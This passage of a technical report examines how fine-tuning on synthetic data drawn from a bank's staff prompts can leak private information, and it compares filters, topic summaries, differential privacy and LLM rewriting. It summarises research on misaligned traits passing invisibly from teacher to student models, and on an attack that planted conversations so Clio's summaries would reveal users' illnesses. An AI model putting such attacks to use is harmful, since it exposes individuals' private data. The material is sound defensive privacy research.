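If the bank trained its model only on synthetic instructions, an attacker would extract those. The attacker could search them for names or try the attacks Meeus and colleagues developed for synthetic text, although the extracted copy of the dataset would be incomplete and altered. Releasing a model's weights therefore partly undoes the protection of keeping its synthetic training data private. If the training set also included real prompts, the attacker might extract those directly.

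### Many variants of one seed

Generators often write several differently worded versions of each seed. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how far varied wording prevents memorization. They placed 100-token canaries (a token is a word or part of a word) in a model's training data together with altered copies, then ran membership inference on the originals. They also measured how the attack's success grew with the number of exact copies, so they could express each altered copy as a fraction of an exact one.

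| Change to the copy | Worth of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The ranges cover the four small models that Shilov and colleagues tested, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They measured the paraphrases on one of these models, GPT-Neo.

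If the bank's generator writes 20 variants of the chemotherapy prompt, light edits might have the same effect as 12 or 13 exact copies, and paraphrases the same effect as about 3 to 7. This is only a rough guide, because the training data in the experiments also included the original canary, and the bank's training data might not include the original prompt.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the most words from the original and contributed the most to memorization. Replacing 10% of the tokens with plausible substitutes, rather than random ones, raised a copy's contribution only from 0.54 to 0.65 of an exact copy's. Thorough rewording therefore helps prevent a model from memorizing a sentence, but it helps much less with a name or figure that every version repeats. If all 20 variants mention Dana Whitlock and chemotherapy, the model trains on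 that association 20 times, however different the rest of the text is. Shilov and colleagues' data gives some support to this worry. When they broke a canary into 20-token pieces and scattered them separately through the training data, a full set of pieces still contributed about half as much to memorization as an exact copy.

Removing duplicates before training doesn't solve the problem, because common tools look for long identical passages and miss near-copies. Shilov and colleagues examined sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in web text. After they simulated removing every copy that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original, a typical sequence still had about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of it. Self-Instruct's overlap filter would also let through many versions of the same request.

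### What a student model picks up from its teacher

Distillation adds another possible route, because the teacher may itself have memorized private text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web texts and used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter one. For comparison, they fine-tuned another small model on the same texts without a teacher. They counted a text as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

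The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the texts, the small model trained without a teacher 0.17%, and the student 0.07%. To find out what had come from the teacher, Borkar and colleagues looked at the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorized and the model without a teacher had not. The student had memorized 18 of them, about 0.9%.

In that version, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Many companies can obtain only a teacher's written output, so the researchers also trained a student on text the teacher wrote. This student memorized about as much overall, but it picked up 50 of the teacher's 1,955 texts, or 2.6%. Borkar and colleagues suggest that a student trained on full probabilities can stay uncertain about a difficult text even when the teacher is confident, whereas training on written text raises the probability the student gives to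 that exact wording.

These low figures are encouraging, but they don't transfer directly to the bank. In the first version the student trained on the real texts, and in the second it received the first 50 tokens of each one, so neither version used purely synthetic data. The test also counted only exact copies, so it would miss a reworded secret. Dankers and Raunak found in 2025 that in machine translation, students typically do inherit what their teachers memorized.

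Nearly all the text the student memorized was easy for every model, and such text tended to compress well, as repetitive text does. Borkar and colleagues used each text's compressed size and the teacher's perplexity to predict almost perfectly which texts the student would memorize. When they removed the 706 texts that a student had memorized and trained a new student, it memorized only four. Such a check might flag a price list, because its layout repeats, but miss a one-off remark about a colleague's illness.

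A teacher can also influence its student in ways that nobody can see in the text the teacher writes. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They checked that the sequences contained only numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 10% of the time.

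This does not show that number sequences could carry details of the merger too, because a trait is much simpler than a record. Picking one favourite from ten animals takes about 3 bits of information, while a ten-digit phone number takes about 33. The instruction to prefer owls also affected everything the teacher wrote, so thousands of examples could push the student in the same direction. A phone number that appeared once in the teacher's training data would affect unrelated text far less.

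Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start with the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates it on any data will, except in rare cases, move towards what the teacher learned. In theory, that could include a record such as a phone number. But the proof doesn't establish how far the student moves, and the experiments tested preferences and behaviour, not whether a student could recite its teacher's training data. The effect also disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, unless those models behaved very similarly. A worried company can choose unrelated base models for the generator and the customized model, though this wouldn't stop the customized model from learning a name that appears in the synthetic text.

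### Which fine-tuning methods expose the most

Once a secret is in the training text, the fine-tuning method affects how easily an attacker can detect it. Marek and colleagues compared four methods on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and head fine-tuning adjusts only the last layer. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains extra vectors that act like text added before each prompt. The fourth method was LoRA. The researchers trained the models to similar levels of performance so that no method would seem private only because it had learned less.

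The table gives average AUCs. "Familiar" data came from the same sources as the model's original training data, and "unfamiliar" data was chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles. The simple attack compares the fine-tuned model's predictions with the base model's. The strong attack uses a second model that the attacker fine-tuned on similar data.

| Method | Weights trained | Simple attack, no DP: unfamiliar | Simple attack, no DP: familiar | Strong attack, ε = 8: unfamiliar | Strong attack, ε = 8: familiar |
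|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1 million | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Head | 100 million | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Prefix | 130 million | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Full | 1 billion | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

LoRA did best or nearly best in every column. Without differential privacy, though, it gave little protection against the strong attack, which scored 1.00 in almost every case and 0.86 for LoRA on the chat dialogues.

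Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a serious practical risk and recommend values below 0.1. However, at ε = 0.1 the strong attack averaged an AUC of 0.75 against full fine-tuning on familiar data. If delta is negligible, differential privacy limits the AUC of any membership attack to e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is about 0.525 at that setting. Either the training didn't deliver the stated guarantee, or something other than membership, such as the data used to train the attacker's own model, helped the attack separate members from non-members. Both explanations cast doubt on the same attack's scores at ε = 8, where the simple attack stayed between 0.50 and 0.58.

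Other comparisons without differential privacy also mostly find less leakage with LoRA. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), an attack on Llama-2-7B identified 99.0% of training-set members after full fine-tuning and 17.6% after LoRA, at a false positive rate of 1%. For the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 82.6% and 1.5%. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models copied almost no text after LoRA.

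But *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that LoRA exposed a canary's secret code as much as full fine-tuning did, while prefix tuning exposed it much less. The length of training may explain the disagreement. In an experiment in *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) with a canary repeated ten times, LoRA was about as private as training with differential privacy for most of the run, then gradually became less private, especially on a larger model. So LoRA is a sensible default, but its privacy advantage can shrink during a long run on repeated text.

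### The conditions that matter for the bank

How often the model trains on the same subject depends on several decisions, which different engineers may make. If all six merger prompts become seeds, the generator writes 20 variants of each, and training passes over the data four times, the model trains on text about the merger 480 times. With one variant per prompt and a single pass, it would do so six times. The bank can cap the number of variants per seed, but it should also cap them per subject, because several employees may have written about the same secret.

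A smaller adapter (the set of weights that LoRA adds) can store less such text, and stopping training earlier leaves fewer steps in which to memorize it. Neither measure puts a known limit on how much is memorized, and even an adapter as small as Yu and colleagues' could hold a great many names and phone numbers.

A bank that keeps the customized model on its own servers and returns only text prevents outsiders from measuring the exact probability of a suspected sentence and makes it harder for them to extract training instructions in bulk. If it lets a supplier or subsidiary download the model, it loses both protections and can't restore them later. Sharing only the adapter is just as risky when the base model is public, because the recipient can combine the two.

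When a provider trains one model for several banks, more people can search it for secrets, including a rival's employees, who can question it about what it learned from the merger prompts. Giving each bank its own adapter keeps that knowledge separate, as long as the provider hasn't trained the shared base model or generator on any bank's prompts.

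## Removing identifiers and withholding rare content

The most direct protection is to remove sensitive content from the seed prompts, because the generator can't leak a secret it never receives. Statistical disclosure control suggests that the bank first remove direct identifiers, such as names and account numbers, and make indirect ones, such as job titles and places, less precise. The bank would then withhold content that appears in too few people's prompts and limit how much each person contributes. Finally, it would weigh the remaining risk against the usefulness of what is left. Statistical offices developed these steps mainly for tables, and most are harder to apply to prompts.

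### Finding names and numbers

Companies mostly rely on software to find personal data in prompts because, as Yu and colleagues point out, having people do it would expose the prompts to them. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 missed some personal information in more than 20% of documents, though it still did far better than other tools of the time.

A current example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop, so the bank could use it without sending prompts to another firm. It marks eight kinds of text: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the main benchmark, the filter found 98% of the personal data, measured in tokens (its recall), and 94% of the text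 it flagged was personal (its precision).

A filter with 98% recall still leaves identifiers in many documents. If it catches each identifier with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, it catches all ten identifiers in a document only 82% of the time.

Recall also depends heavily on context. The researchers wrote simple test sentences in which a clue, such as "my home landline number", came before the personal data, came after it, or was missing.

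| Type of data | Recall, no clue | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Names | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Dates | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Addresses | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight types | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

This matters for prompts because people paste in spreadsheet columns and fragments of forms, where the clue may be missing or far away. Recall also fell to 63% when the data contained unusual spacing and to 67% when digits were written as words. De Bourcy and colleagues say the filter may miss uncommon names, initials and unfamiliar password formats.

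An independent evaluation found lower recall. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the filter on 32 benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. Recall was 84% on English customer-support text, 82% on medical text and only 49% on English financial documents, where the filter missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits. Uppala counted a detection only if its start and end were exactly right, so some of these misses were partial detections. Precision was 46% on the customer-support text, so more than half of what the filter marked there didn't match the benchmark's labels. If the bank removed everything the filter marked, it would lose a good deal of harmless text.

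Training the filter on similar text helps. De Bourcy and colleagues raised recall from 80% to 96% on a collection of medical and legal questions by training the filter on a tenth of the available examples. But the collection labels only the details of the person asking. A filter trained on it might learn to leave in other people's names, including the name of the manager's colleague, so the bank would do better to train the filter on a labeled sample of its own prompts.

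Yu and colleagues estimate that Chatbot Arena had about one sensitive passage for every ten instructions. At that rate, the bank's 50,000 prompts would contain about 5,000 such passages. A detector with 98% recall would miss about 100 of them, and one with 84% recall would miss about 800.

Even if the filter worked perfectly, it would leave most of the bank's secrets in the prompts, because it has no category for illnesses, mergers or prices. It would remove the name from the manager's prompt but leave the request to rearrange Friday's rota because someone is having chemotherapy. OpenAI describes the filter as one layer of protection and warns against treating its output as anonymous.

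### Ordinary details that identify someone

Anyone who works at the manager's branch could still tell who the unnamed person is. An outsider could too, given enough harmless details. Suppose the prompt mentions three details that a detector of names and numbers would not flag: one of 40 equally large branches, a job that one employee in ten holds, and part-time hours, which one in five works. If these facts are independent, they narrow the bank's 2,000 employees down to 2,000 / (40 × 10 × 5), or one person on average.

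The usual remedy is to generalize. If the prompt gave only one of four regions and a job category that covers half the staff, it would fit about 250 people. "Chemotherapy" could become "a long absence". But the synthetic instructions then lose some of the detail that made real prompts worth using. It is also hard to know how much to generalize, because that depends on what the reader already knows. A colleague who has noticed the employee's absence could identify them from far fewer details than a stranger would need.

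### Withholding what too few people share

Statisticians have a precise target for tables, called k-anonymity. A table meets it if every combination of indirect identifiers in the table appears in at least k records. With k = 10, someone who knows a person's branch, job and age band can't narrow the search to fewer than ten rows. A threshold rule applies the same idea to published results. For example, an office might publish a figure only if at least ten people contributed to it.

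Suppose the bank uses a topic only if at least 10 employees have written about it. The bank withholds the illness, which appears in one person's prompt, and the merger, which three people mentioned. The price list passes because 400 people quoted it. The rule protects individuals because every topic that passes is shared by at least 10 people, but it doesn't protect a company secret that all of those people know. The more widely the staff use a confidential document, the more likely it is to pass.

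The bank could filter out the price list separately by searching the prompts for its products and figures. Doing the same for the merger would be harder, since giving engineers a list of secret projects to search for would reveal it to them. A provider that trains one model for many banks can instead require a topic to come from at least ten banks, which would exclude any single bank's price list.

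It also matters for the merger whether the threshold counts prompts or people. Three people wrote six prompts about it, so a threshold of five prompts would let it through. Limiting each person's contribution helps for a similar reason. The bank's employees wrote 25 prompts each on average, but a few heavy users may have written hundreds, and their habits and private concerns could dominate the seeds. Capping price-list prompts at two per person would leave at most 800 of the 3,000, which reduces repetition but doesn't remove the secret.

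All these rules are hard to apply to free text because it has no columns. Almost every prompt is unique, so a rule that compared exact wording would withhold nearly everything. The bank has to decide which prompts are about the same thing, and any phrase in them might identify someone. If it puts the chemotherapy prompt in a broad group about staff absences, the group may pass the threshold while the prompt still mentions the illness. Very narrow groups would make the bank withhold useful topics.

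Thresholds can fail even for simple counts. Suppose the bank reports that 12 employees asked about redundancy terms, and that 11 of them work outside its Leeds office. Both numbers pass the threshold, but subtracting one from the other reveals that one person in Leeds asked. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) notes that automatic rules can miss such differencing attacks. Two releases of synthetic data could leak information in the same way if a topic appears only after one more person has written about it.

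### Seeds made from topic summaries

A company can also give the generator topic descriptions instead of real prompts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces such descriptions. Anthropic built the system to study how people use its assistant, so using its output as seeds would be a new application.

Clio first has a model summarize each conversation and leave out private information. It converts the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then writes a description of each remaining group, again with instructions to omit private details, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain them. The bank's generator could write as many new requests as it needs from a description such as "rearranging staff rotas around absences", without seeing the manager's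 prompt.

Tamkin and colleagues used a model to judge how much private information remained at each stage for 5,000 conversations. It appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The judge's standard covers small organizations as well as individuals, so a description that named the merger partner might fail even if enough people had mentioned it. Text that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people passes. That threshold suits a public service, but the bank has only 2,000 employees, so almost any detail about one of them would be too specific.

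In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They mixed 100 invented medical chats with real ones and ran the system with four families of models. The individual summaries still contained the illness for 39% to 73% of the medical chats, partly because the instructions mentioned names and addresses but not illnesses.

The attackers then planted conversations that fell into the same group as the target's, so the group reached the minimum size with only one real person in it. The planted text also steered the description towards revealing the illness. In the 163 cases where this worked, Clio's final check flagged none of the descriptions and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender are common information, but those details together had been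 enough to find the target.

The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. Among 100,000 chats, with Claude models running the system, it recovered the illness for 2% of targets. An outside audit that Anthropic commissioned and that was reported in August 2026 failed to identify any users, although Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider planted conversations. Nine extra accounts would also be harder for an attacker to get at a bank than on a public website. Still, the minimum group size protects people only if the accounts belong to different, real people.

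Fixed categories would make this kind of manipulation harder. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts chats under predefined labels, which in effect structure the text like a table, and publishes only results aggregated over 100 users. But for the bank, a list written in advance will miss tasks nobody thought of. Clio's threshold also drops rare topics, which may be the ones a customized model needs help with.

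### Summaries with a privacy guarantee

Clio's protection depends on how well several models follow instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system whose privacy guarantee holds even if the models follow them badly. The system groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds random noise to the size of each group, and skips groups whose noisy size falls below a threshold. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. That last step is post-processing, so it can't weaken the guarantee.

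The noise in the group sizes is a whole number, and the chance that it adds at least m is

e^(−εm) / (1 + e^(−ε))

With a threshold of 10 and ε = 1 for this step, an illness prompt that forms a group by itself needs noise of at least 9 to pass, which has a probability of about 0.009%. The six merger prompts need noise of at least 4, which has a probability of about 1.3%. Urania counts conversations, so the merger gets no extra protection from having only three authors. Even if the merger group passed, its description would be unlikely to name the merger partner unless the name was on the keyword list.

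Strong privacy guarantees removed most of the topics. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of a million chats and measured how well its topics matched those of a system without privacy protection. At a total ε of about 17, the match was 0.72 out of 1. At a total ε of about 5, it fell to 0.08, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The bank has far fewer prompts, so the same noise would probably hide even more of its topics.

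Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident guesses were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, all of its confident guesses were correct with one model family. Both settings give far weaker privacy protection than anyone would normally choose, so these results provide little evidence about how Urania would perform at a sensible setting.

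Google has already applied the method to real prompts for making and editing images, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five such methods with strict guarantees. But Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, so someone who raises the same private matter in twenty gets much weaker protection.

### Why distance from the real data proves little

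Companies often check finished synthetic data by measuring the distance from each synthetic record to the most similar real one, called the distance to closest record (DCR). In a common version of the test, the tester withholds some real records from the generator. The synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training records than the withheld records are, usually judged at the 5th percentile of these distances.

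*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes counting how many synthetic records lie closer to a training record than to a set-aside one. If the share is near half, the synthetic data seems no closer to one group than to the other, which should let any individual plausibly deny having been in the training data.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic data could pass distance-based privacy tests and still leak information about training records. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables with three older kinds of generator. In seven of nine combinations of generator and source table, every synthetic table passed. Yet in most combinations, membership inference worked for a significant share of the 100 unusual records they tested. Some ordinary records were vulnerable too. When they attacked all 1,000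 training records in one combination, the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54.

In one US census table, only one person's native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained on this person's record produced that value in 92% of their synthetic tables, while generators trained without it never did, so its presence revealed that the person was in the training data. But the synthetic records with that value differed from the real one in so many of the remaining 14 columns that other synthetic records matched it more closely.

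These experiments used tables, but a prompt can leak in the same way. For example, the invented request for a card to Dana Whitlock would pass Self-Instruct's overlap filter and still reveal the chemotherapy. The sound part of the distance test is its use of set-aside records. Amin and colleagues also used set-aside records, but looked for rare details instead of overall similarity.

Filtering by distance can increase leakage. If the bank deletes every synthetic instruction that exactly matches a real prompt, a conspicuous gap in a large enough dataset can reveal that the prompt exists. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reconstructed 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data using only a generator's output and the results of similarity tests. Adding differential privacy to the generator didn't stop them, because each test used the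 real data again without privacy protection.

### Deciding what to release

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In trusted research environments, secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data such as health records, staff check every result for disclosure risk before it leaves. They developed these checks for tables and graphs that a person can read, as *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) explains, and nobody can read a trained model's weights in the same way. According to *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025), a study of UK environments found that they lacked both the understanding and the tools to check trained models.

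The SACRO project's software runs automatic checks on tables and conventional statistics and leaves the decision to a human checker. For trained models, the project offers a package presented in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022). The package first assesses whether how the model was trained makes disclosure likely, then runs simulated attacks on the finished model.

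The bank could organize its decision the same way. Before training, a checker who didn't build the pipeline would look at the threshold, the cap and a sample of what the filter missed. Afterwards, the checker would see the results of attacks on the synthetic instructions and the model, and a measure of how much the protections reduced the model's usefulness. The checker would also need to know which business information is confidential, because the price list would pass both the threshold and the personal-data filter.

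## Having a language model rewrite the prompts

A personal-data filter removes Dana Whitlock's name from the manager's prompt but leaves in the mention of chemotherapy. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt can give the colleague a new name and a different reason for being away, and the result still reads like a real request for help with a rota. But the protection depends on how well the model rewrites each prompt. If it leaves a detail in, no mathematical guarantee limits what an attacker can do with that detail.

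### Two ways to instruct the rewriter

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of rewriting with its alternatives. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, tested two instructions on medical records. The same instructions could apply to a prompt such as "Help me rearrange Friday's rota because Dana Whitlock is having chemotherapy".

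The plain instruction is to paraphrase the prompt and keep every fact. A faithful result would be "Dana Whitlock is in chemotherapy, so I need a new rota for Friday". The privacy-aware instruction is to invent a believable replacement for any detail rare or distinctive enough to identify the person, and to leave common details alone. The result might be "Help me rearrange Tuesday's rota because Priya Nolan is having a knee operation".

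The privacy-aware instruction also rules out placeholders such as "[NAME]". If placeholders replace 98 out of 100 names, the two remaining real names are easy to spot, whereas a reader can't tell which two are real if the other 98 are replaced with invented names. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* relies on the same idea, which specialists in medical records call "hiding in plain sight".

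The instruction leaves a lot to the model's judgement. Chemotherapy is a common treatment, so the model could follow the instruction exactly and still keep it in the rewritten prompt.

### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial patient records, each with a name, an address, health problems and medicines. They added 100 canaries, which were similar records whose list of medicines ended with a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib". Twenty canaries appeared once each in the training data, and four other groups of twenty appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times each. This brought the training set to 7,340 records, nearly a third of them canaries.

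They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and gpt-oss-20b, using LoRA. In some runs, they changed the data before training, either by scrubbing it with OpenAI's Privacy Filter or by having a model rewrite every record. The rewriter was GPT-5.5 or the small Qwen3.5-4B, and it rewrote each copy of a canary separately. In other runs, they kept the original records and changed the training. One of these runs used DP-SGD at ε = 8. DP-SGD limits each record's effect on the model and masks it with noise.

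Another used Goldfish loss. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to predict every token of a record. Goldfish loss skips about a quarter of the tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them and should make errors there when reproducing the record. The surrounding text determines which tokens are skipped, so identical copies of a record always have the same gaps.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave each fine-tuned model the original canary record up to the made-up drug. They ranked the true drug name against 6,300 other made-up names by the probability the model gave to each, and converted the rank into a score called exposure:

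exposure = log₂(6,301) − log₂(rank)

A drug ranked first scores 12.6 bits, and random ranking averages about 1.4 bits. The table also shows the share of canaries whose drug ranked first.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B: exposure | Qwen3.5-4B: ranked first | gpt-oss-20b: exposure | gpt-oss-20b: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
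| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish loss | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 | 30% | 4.91 | 7% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 | 24% | 4.03 | 6% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

Scrubbing made little difference. After direct fine-tuning, the Qwen model produced a drug name in 16% of samples if it had trained on it once, and in 99% if it had trained on it 64 times. With scrubbing, the rates were 7% and 94%. The filter left drug names in because they aren't identifiers. In the one canary that the researchers print in full, it also left in the patient's date of birth.

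Goldfish loss helped more, but leakage on the Qwen model still levelled off at 30–40%. This may be because the method sometimes skips none of the tokens in a secret. If a drug name has four tokens and the method skips each with a probability of one in four, there is a 32% chance that it skips none of them and the model learns the whole name. The method also depends on exact repetition, so that it skips the same tokens each time. The bank's six merger prompts all have different wording, so the method would skip different parts of each, and the model could learn the partner's name from the prompts together.

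Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 brought the average close to that of a model that had never seen the records, but on the Qwen model, the made-up drug still ranked first for five of the 100 canaries. Among the canaries repeated 16 times, the model produced the most exposed drug in 0.5% of samples, while the next most exposed had a probability of about one in a hundred billion.

The more often a detail appears in the prompts, the more chances a rewriter has to leave it in. If the rewriter fails to remove the drug 1% of the time, there is a 47% chance that at least one of 64 copies keeps it. At the same rate, about 30 of the bank's 3,000 price-list prompts would still contain the prices.

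DP-SGD leaked least. None of its 100 canaries ranked first, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. But it did worse than most of the other methods on capability, which Zhao and colleagues measured by how well the models predicted unseen records and the last medicine in each. Direct fine-tuning did best on these measures, and privacy-aware rewriting came close.

### What made a rewriter better

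Stronger rewriters generally leaked less. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series, each later version protected the canaries better when given the privacy-aware instruction, though the fine-tuned models' capability didn't improve as steadily.

The instruction to protect privacy reduced exposure much more for the strong rewriter than for the weak one. With the Qwen model as the target, exposure fell from 6.86 to 2.21 bits when GPT-5.5 rewrote the prompts, but only from 7.85 to 6.94 bits when Qwen3.5-4B did. A bank that wants to keep its prompts on its own servers may therefore gain little from the instruction if it uses a model small enough to run cheaply there.

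A weak rewriter can also damage the content. In the printed canary, Qwen3.5-4B replaced a patient's heart disease with a different heart condition and gave a contraceptive tablet the brand name of a patch. When it summarized the record and then expanded the summary, it wrote that the 29-year-old patient had "menopausal lung cancer". Invented details matter less in a request about a rota, but if the rewriter garbles a question about mortgage rules, the customized model will be trained on a nonsensical prompt.

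Using more computation to rewrite the prompts didn't consistently improve results. Letting the rewriter reason before answering was usually better than no reasoning, but more reasoning didn't reliably reduce leakage or raise capability. Summarizing each record before rewriting it gave similar or lower capability and didn't consistently improve privacy. Training once on five different rewrites of each record was slightly worse than training five times on one rewrite, and preparing the rewrites took five times as much computation.

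Fine-tuning a model on every candidate dataset takes a lot of compute, so Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a model could judge the rewrites before any fine-tuning. They asked GPT-5.6-sol to compare each rewrite with its original and score it for privacy and quality. Its privacy scores ranked the datasets in nearly the same order as the leakage test did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. Its quality scores had a correlation of −0.64 with capability, so datasets it rated higher tended to produce less capable models.

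Formatting may explain some of this, including part of the apparent capability gain from the privacy-aware instruction. The capability tests used records in the original list format. In the printed example, GPT-5.5's plain rewrite turned the lists into paragraphs, while its privacy-aware rewrite kept them as lists. A judge might well rate prose higher, but a model trained on prose would be worse at predicting lists.

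The 0.89 correlation is also at the level of whole datasets, so it supports using a judge to choose between two rewriters but doesn't show that the judge can find the rare rewrite that still contains a secret.

### How far the result carries over to prompts

The experiment used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the results would change on a second run. The canaries were built from ordinary records, and most of the results are averages over all 100 canaries or over groups of 20. A person whose record is unlike any other could be at greater risk. The data consisted of medical records in one rigid format. The capability tests didn't measure how well a model follows instructions, which is what alignment data is meant to teach.

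The planted secret was probably easier to catch than most real ones, because a drug name that exists nowhere else is the kind of rare detail the privacy-aware instruction describes. The bank's prices are ordinary numbers, and a rewriter that receives one prompt at a time cannot detect that the same numbers appear in 3,000 other prompts or that they are confidential.

The test may also understate what plain rewriting leaks, because it gave the model the original record in its original format, which the model hadn't seen in training. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorization, trained language models on paraphrases of invented biographies that kept every fact. The models could still supply personal details when questions were worded in new ways. For the larger model and the most repeated biographies, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better after training on paraphrases than after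 training on exact copies, so varied wording can sometimes make a fact easier for a model to learn.

### Recognizing someone after the rewrite

Zhao and colleagues tested for the made-up drug's name but not for the rest of the patient's record. In the example they print, GPT-5.5's privacy-aware rewrite dropped the drug and changed the patient's name, address and age. It kept her miscarriage, her housing trouble, her pneumonia and nearly all of her other problems, in the same order, so someone who knew her could probably still recognize her.

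Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured this kind of recognition on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sanitize and then paraphrase each conversation. They then gave a simulated attacker three reworded facts from an original conversation, and the attacker searched the rewritten collection for the best match. The attacker found the right conversation 74% of the time, compared with 97% for untouched text and 82% for text processed by a commercial tool that only blanks out identifiers.

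Xin and colleagues also scored how much of the original's content was missing from the text the attacker found, from 0 (nothing missing) to 1 (everything missing). Rewritten conversations scored 0.38 and untouched ones 0.15. Text from a small generator fine-tuned on the conversations, without differential privacy, scored 0.83. It also matched the original mix of topics slightly better than the rewrites did, though it was a little less coherent. The rewrites' lower score fits Amin and colleagues' finding that rewrites are easy to trace to their sources. At the bank, a co-worker who already knows about the rota, the branch and the day of the week could find the manager's prompt and read the rest of it.

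An attacker may not need to know anything in advance. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, gave rewritten interviews to AI agents that could search the web. From 1,250 published interviews with professionals about their use of AI, the researchers kept the 53 whose speakers an agent had already identified from the published text. These were the hardest cases to anonymize, so the rates below don't apply to interviews in general. The ranges cover three attacking models.

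| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that replaces identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated, tested rewriting | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

The detailed instruction did worse than the short one. It listed what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model apparently kept the details that identified people. A longer prompt is therefore not necessarily safer, and the bank would have to test its own wording.

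The last row is AURA, the researchers' own method. First, an agent with web search works out which details could identify this particular speaker. A model then tries to guess those details from the text, and AURA rewrites the text until the guesses fail or it reaches a limit. AURA compares the result with the original to find the risky passages, writes several replacements for only those passages, and keeps the version that reveals least, considering lost usefulness only to break ties.

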